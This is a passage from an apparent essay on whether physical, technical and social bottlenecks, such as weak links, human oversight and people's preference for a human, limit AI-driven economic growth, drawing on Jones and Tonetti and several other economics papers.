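This argument exposes a simplification in the weak-link model. Jones and Tonetti treat everything the economy makes as one good, which people can consume, invest or spend on research. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows robot production. A real robot factory needs steel, chips and electricity, but it does not need a kindergarten once it no longer employs parents. Bayesian Investor similarly says that whatever machines still cannot do will not be necessary for "expanding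 Elon Musk's empire".

If that is right, the tasks that people insist on doing for each other would limit what people enjoy but not how fast machines multiply. The factories would still need land, ore, power and planning permission, and someone would have to want what they made. That could be the owners, who might want more chips, rockets or weapons even if ordinary customers wanted nothing more. This seriously challenges the claim that such tasks put a ceiling on growth, though no existing factory can copy itself without people.

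### Physical, technical and social limits

Writers on growth often use "bottleneck" for anything that slows the economy down. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines it more strictly. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes, without showing, that some physical tasks fit this definition, and works out what would follow.

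Only some bottlenecks have anything to do with social networks.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Energy, ore, land, the time a crop or a tumour takes to grow | More supply, or a way to do without |
| Technical | Clumsy robot hands, unreliable models, missing data | Further research and engineering |
| Social | Law, liability, trust, consent, the wish for a human | A change in what people accept, or a way around them |

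Physical and technical limits would slow a perfectly cooperative society just as much as a real one. They can show that a forecast is too early, but they don't support the idea that society sets the pace. Nordmann's lab-on-a-chip example has the same problem, since missing biological knowledge was part of what held the technology back.

Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that people will probably still be doing for several decades. Rewiring a renovated building is mostly a technical problem. Helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night is technical too, but the patient's family may also want a person there. A machine could run a kindergarten class only if parents agreed to leave their children with it. A delicate business deal depends on trust between the two sides. Professional sport is the clearest social case, because a machine can already throw a ball harder than any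 person, but people buy tickets to watch a person do it. Jones and Tonetti offer these tasks as illustrations and do not measure their share of the economy.

Competition between firms can also limit growth, separately from any limits in the technology. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a theoretical model of firms that choose between small, safe inventions and risky, radical ones. AI makes radical inventions easier, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before another replaces it. Under some conditions, firms return to small improvements once automation passes a certain level, and in some of the simulations knowledge then grows more slowly. The paper also cites a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists using AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of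 topics narrowed by almost 5 percent.

### How large are the social limits?

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could technically do 60 percent of tasks, but that the costs of checking its work, accepting liability for it and fitting it into a business keep firms to 80 percent of those, or 48 percent of all tasks. In the simple model with σ at one half and workers staying put, free automation multiplies output by 2.5 if it covers 60 percent of tasks and by about 1.9 if it covers 48 percent. The extra limit would therefore reduce potential output by about a quarter. However, the 80 percent figure has not been measured, and fitting AI into a business is partly a technical problem.

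*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that human checking is the last constraint on growth, and that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of essential oversight would prevent a singularity. This is correct if "singularity" means infinite growth. But in the earlier table, an economy with 1 percent of its tasks left to people is still between 100 and 10,000 times as rich as before, so a social limit that small would not keep life much as it is.

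People may also give up checking when it becomes inconvenient. The software company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI once developers were writing more code than people could check. Those developers could easily undo most mistakes, but surgeons and air traffic controllers can't.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Ten years later, according to Jones, there are more radiologists and they earn more. He explains that radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and that automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. This is good evidence for weak links in general, but it doesn't show whether doctors keep the remaining tasks because machines do them badly, because the law requires a doctor or because patients want one.

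People's preference for a human over a machine is especially hard to measure because it may fade soon after a good alternative arrives. Jones thinks richer people may choose to spend more on art, music and sport that involve other people. But couples stopped relying on friends to introduce them once dating sites offered more choice, and in De Freitas's experiments an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. To test the preference, researchers could offer the same service at the same quality with and without a person, and track over several years how much more customers will pay for the human version.

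Social limits on technology have lasted for very different lengths of time. The Ottoman authorities took nearly three centuries to approve a Turkish press, while American offices accepted remote work within weeks. Competition tends to shorten the delay, as it did in Japan, because a country that insists on human labour may fall behind one that does not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that holding AI back for long would generally require lasting global cooperation, which may not be feasible when the rewards for defecting are so large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. It also criticises many arguments against explosive growth for containing no numbers, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a given obstacle would cut growth from 30 percent to 25 percent or to 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti's paper partly answers that criticism, but it does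 not estimate the effect of social obstacles separately.

Social limits also restrain some uses of AI more than others. A company selling an AI doctor needs regulators, insurers and patients to agree, while someone using AI to attack a bank needs no one's consent. Jones therefore warns that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward, because damage to one necessary link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it.
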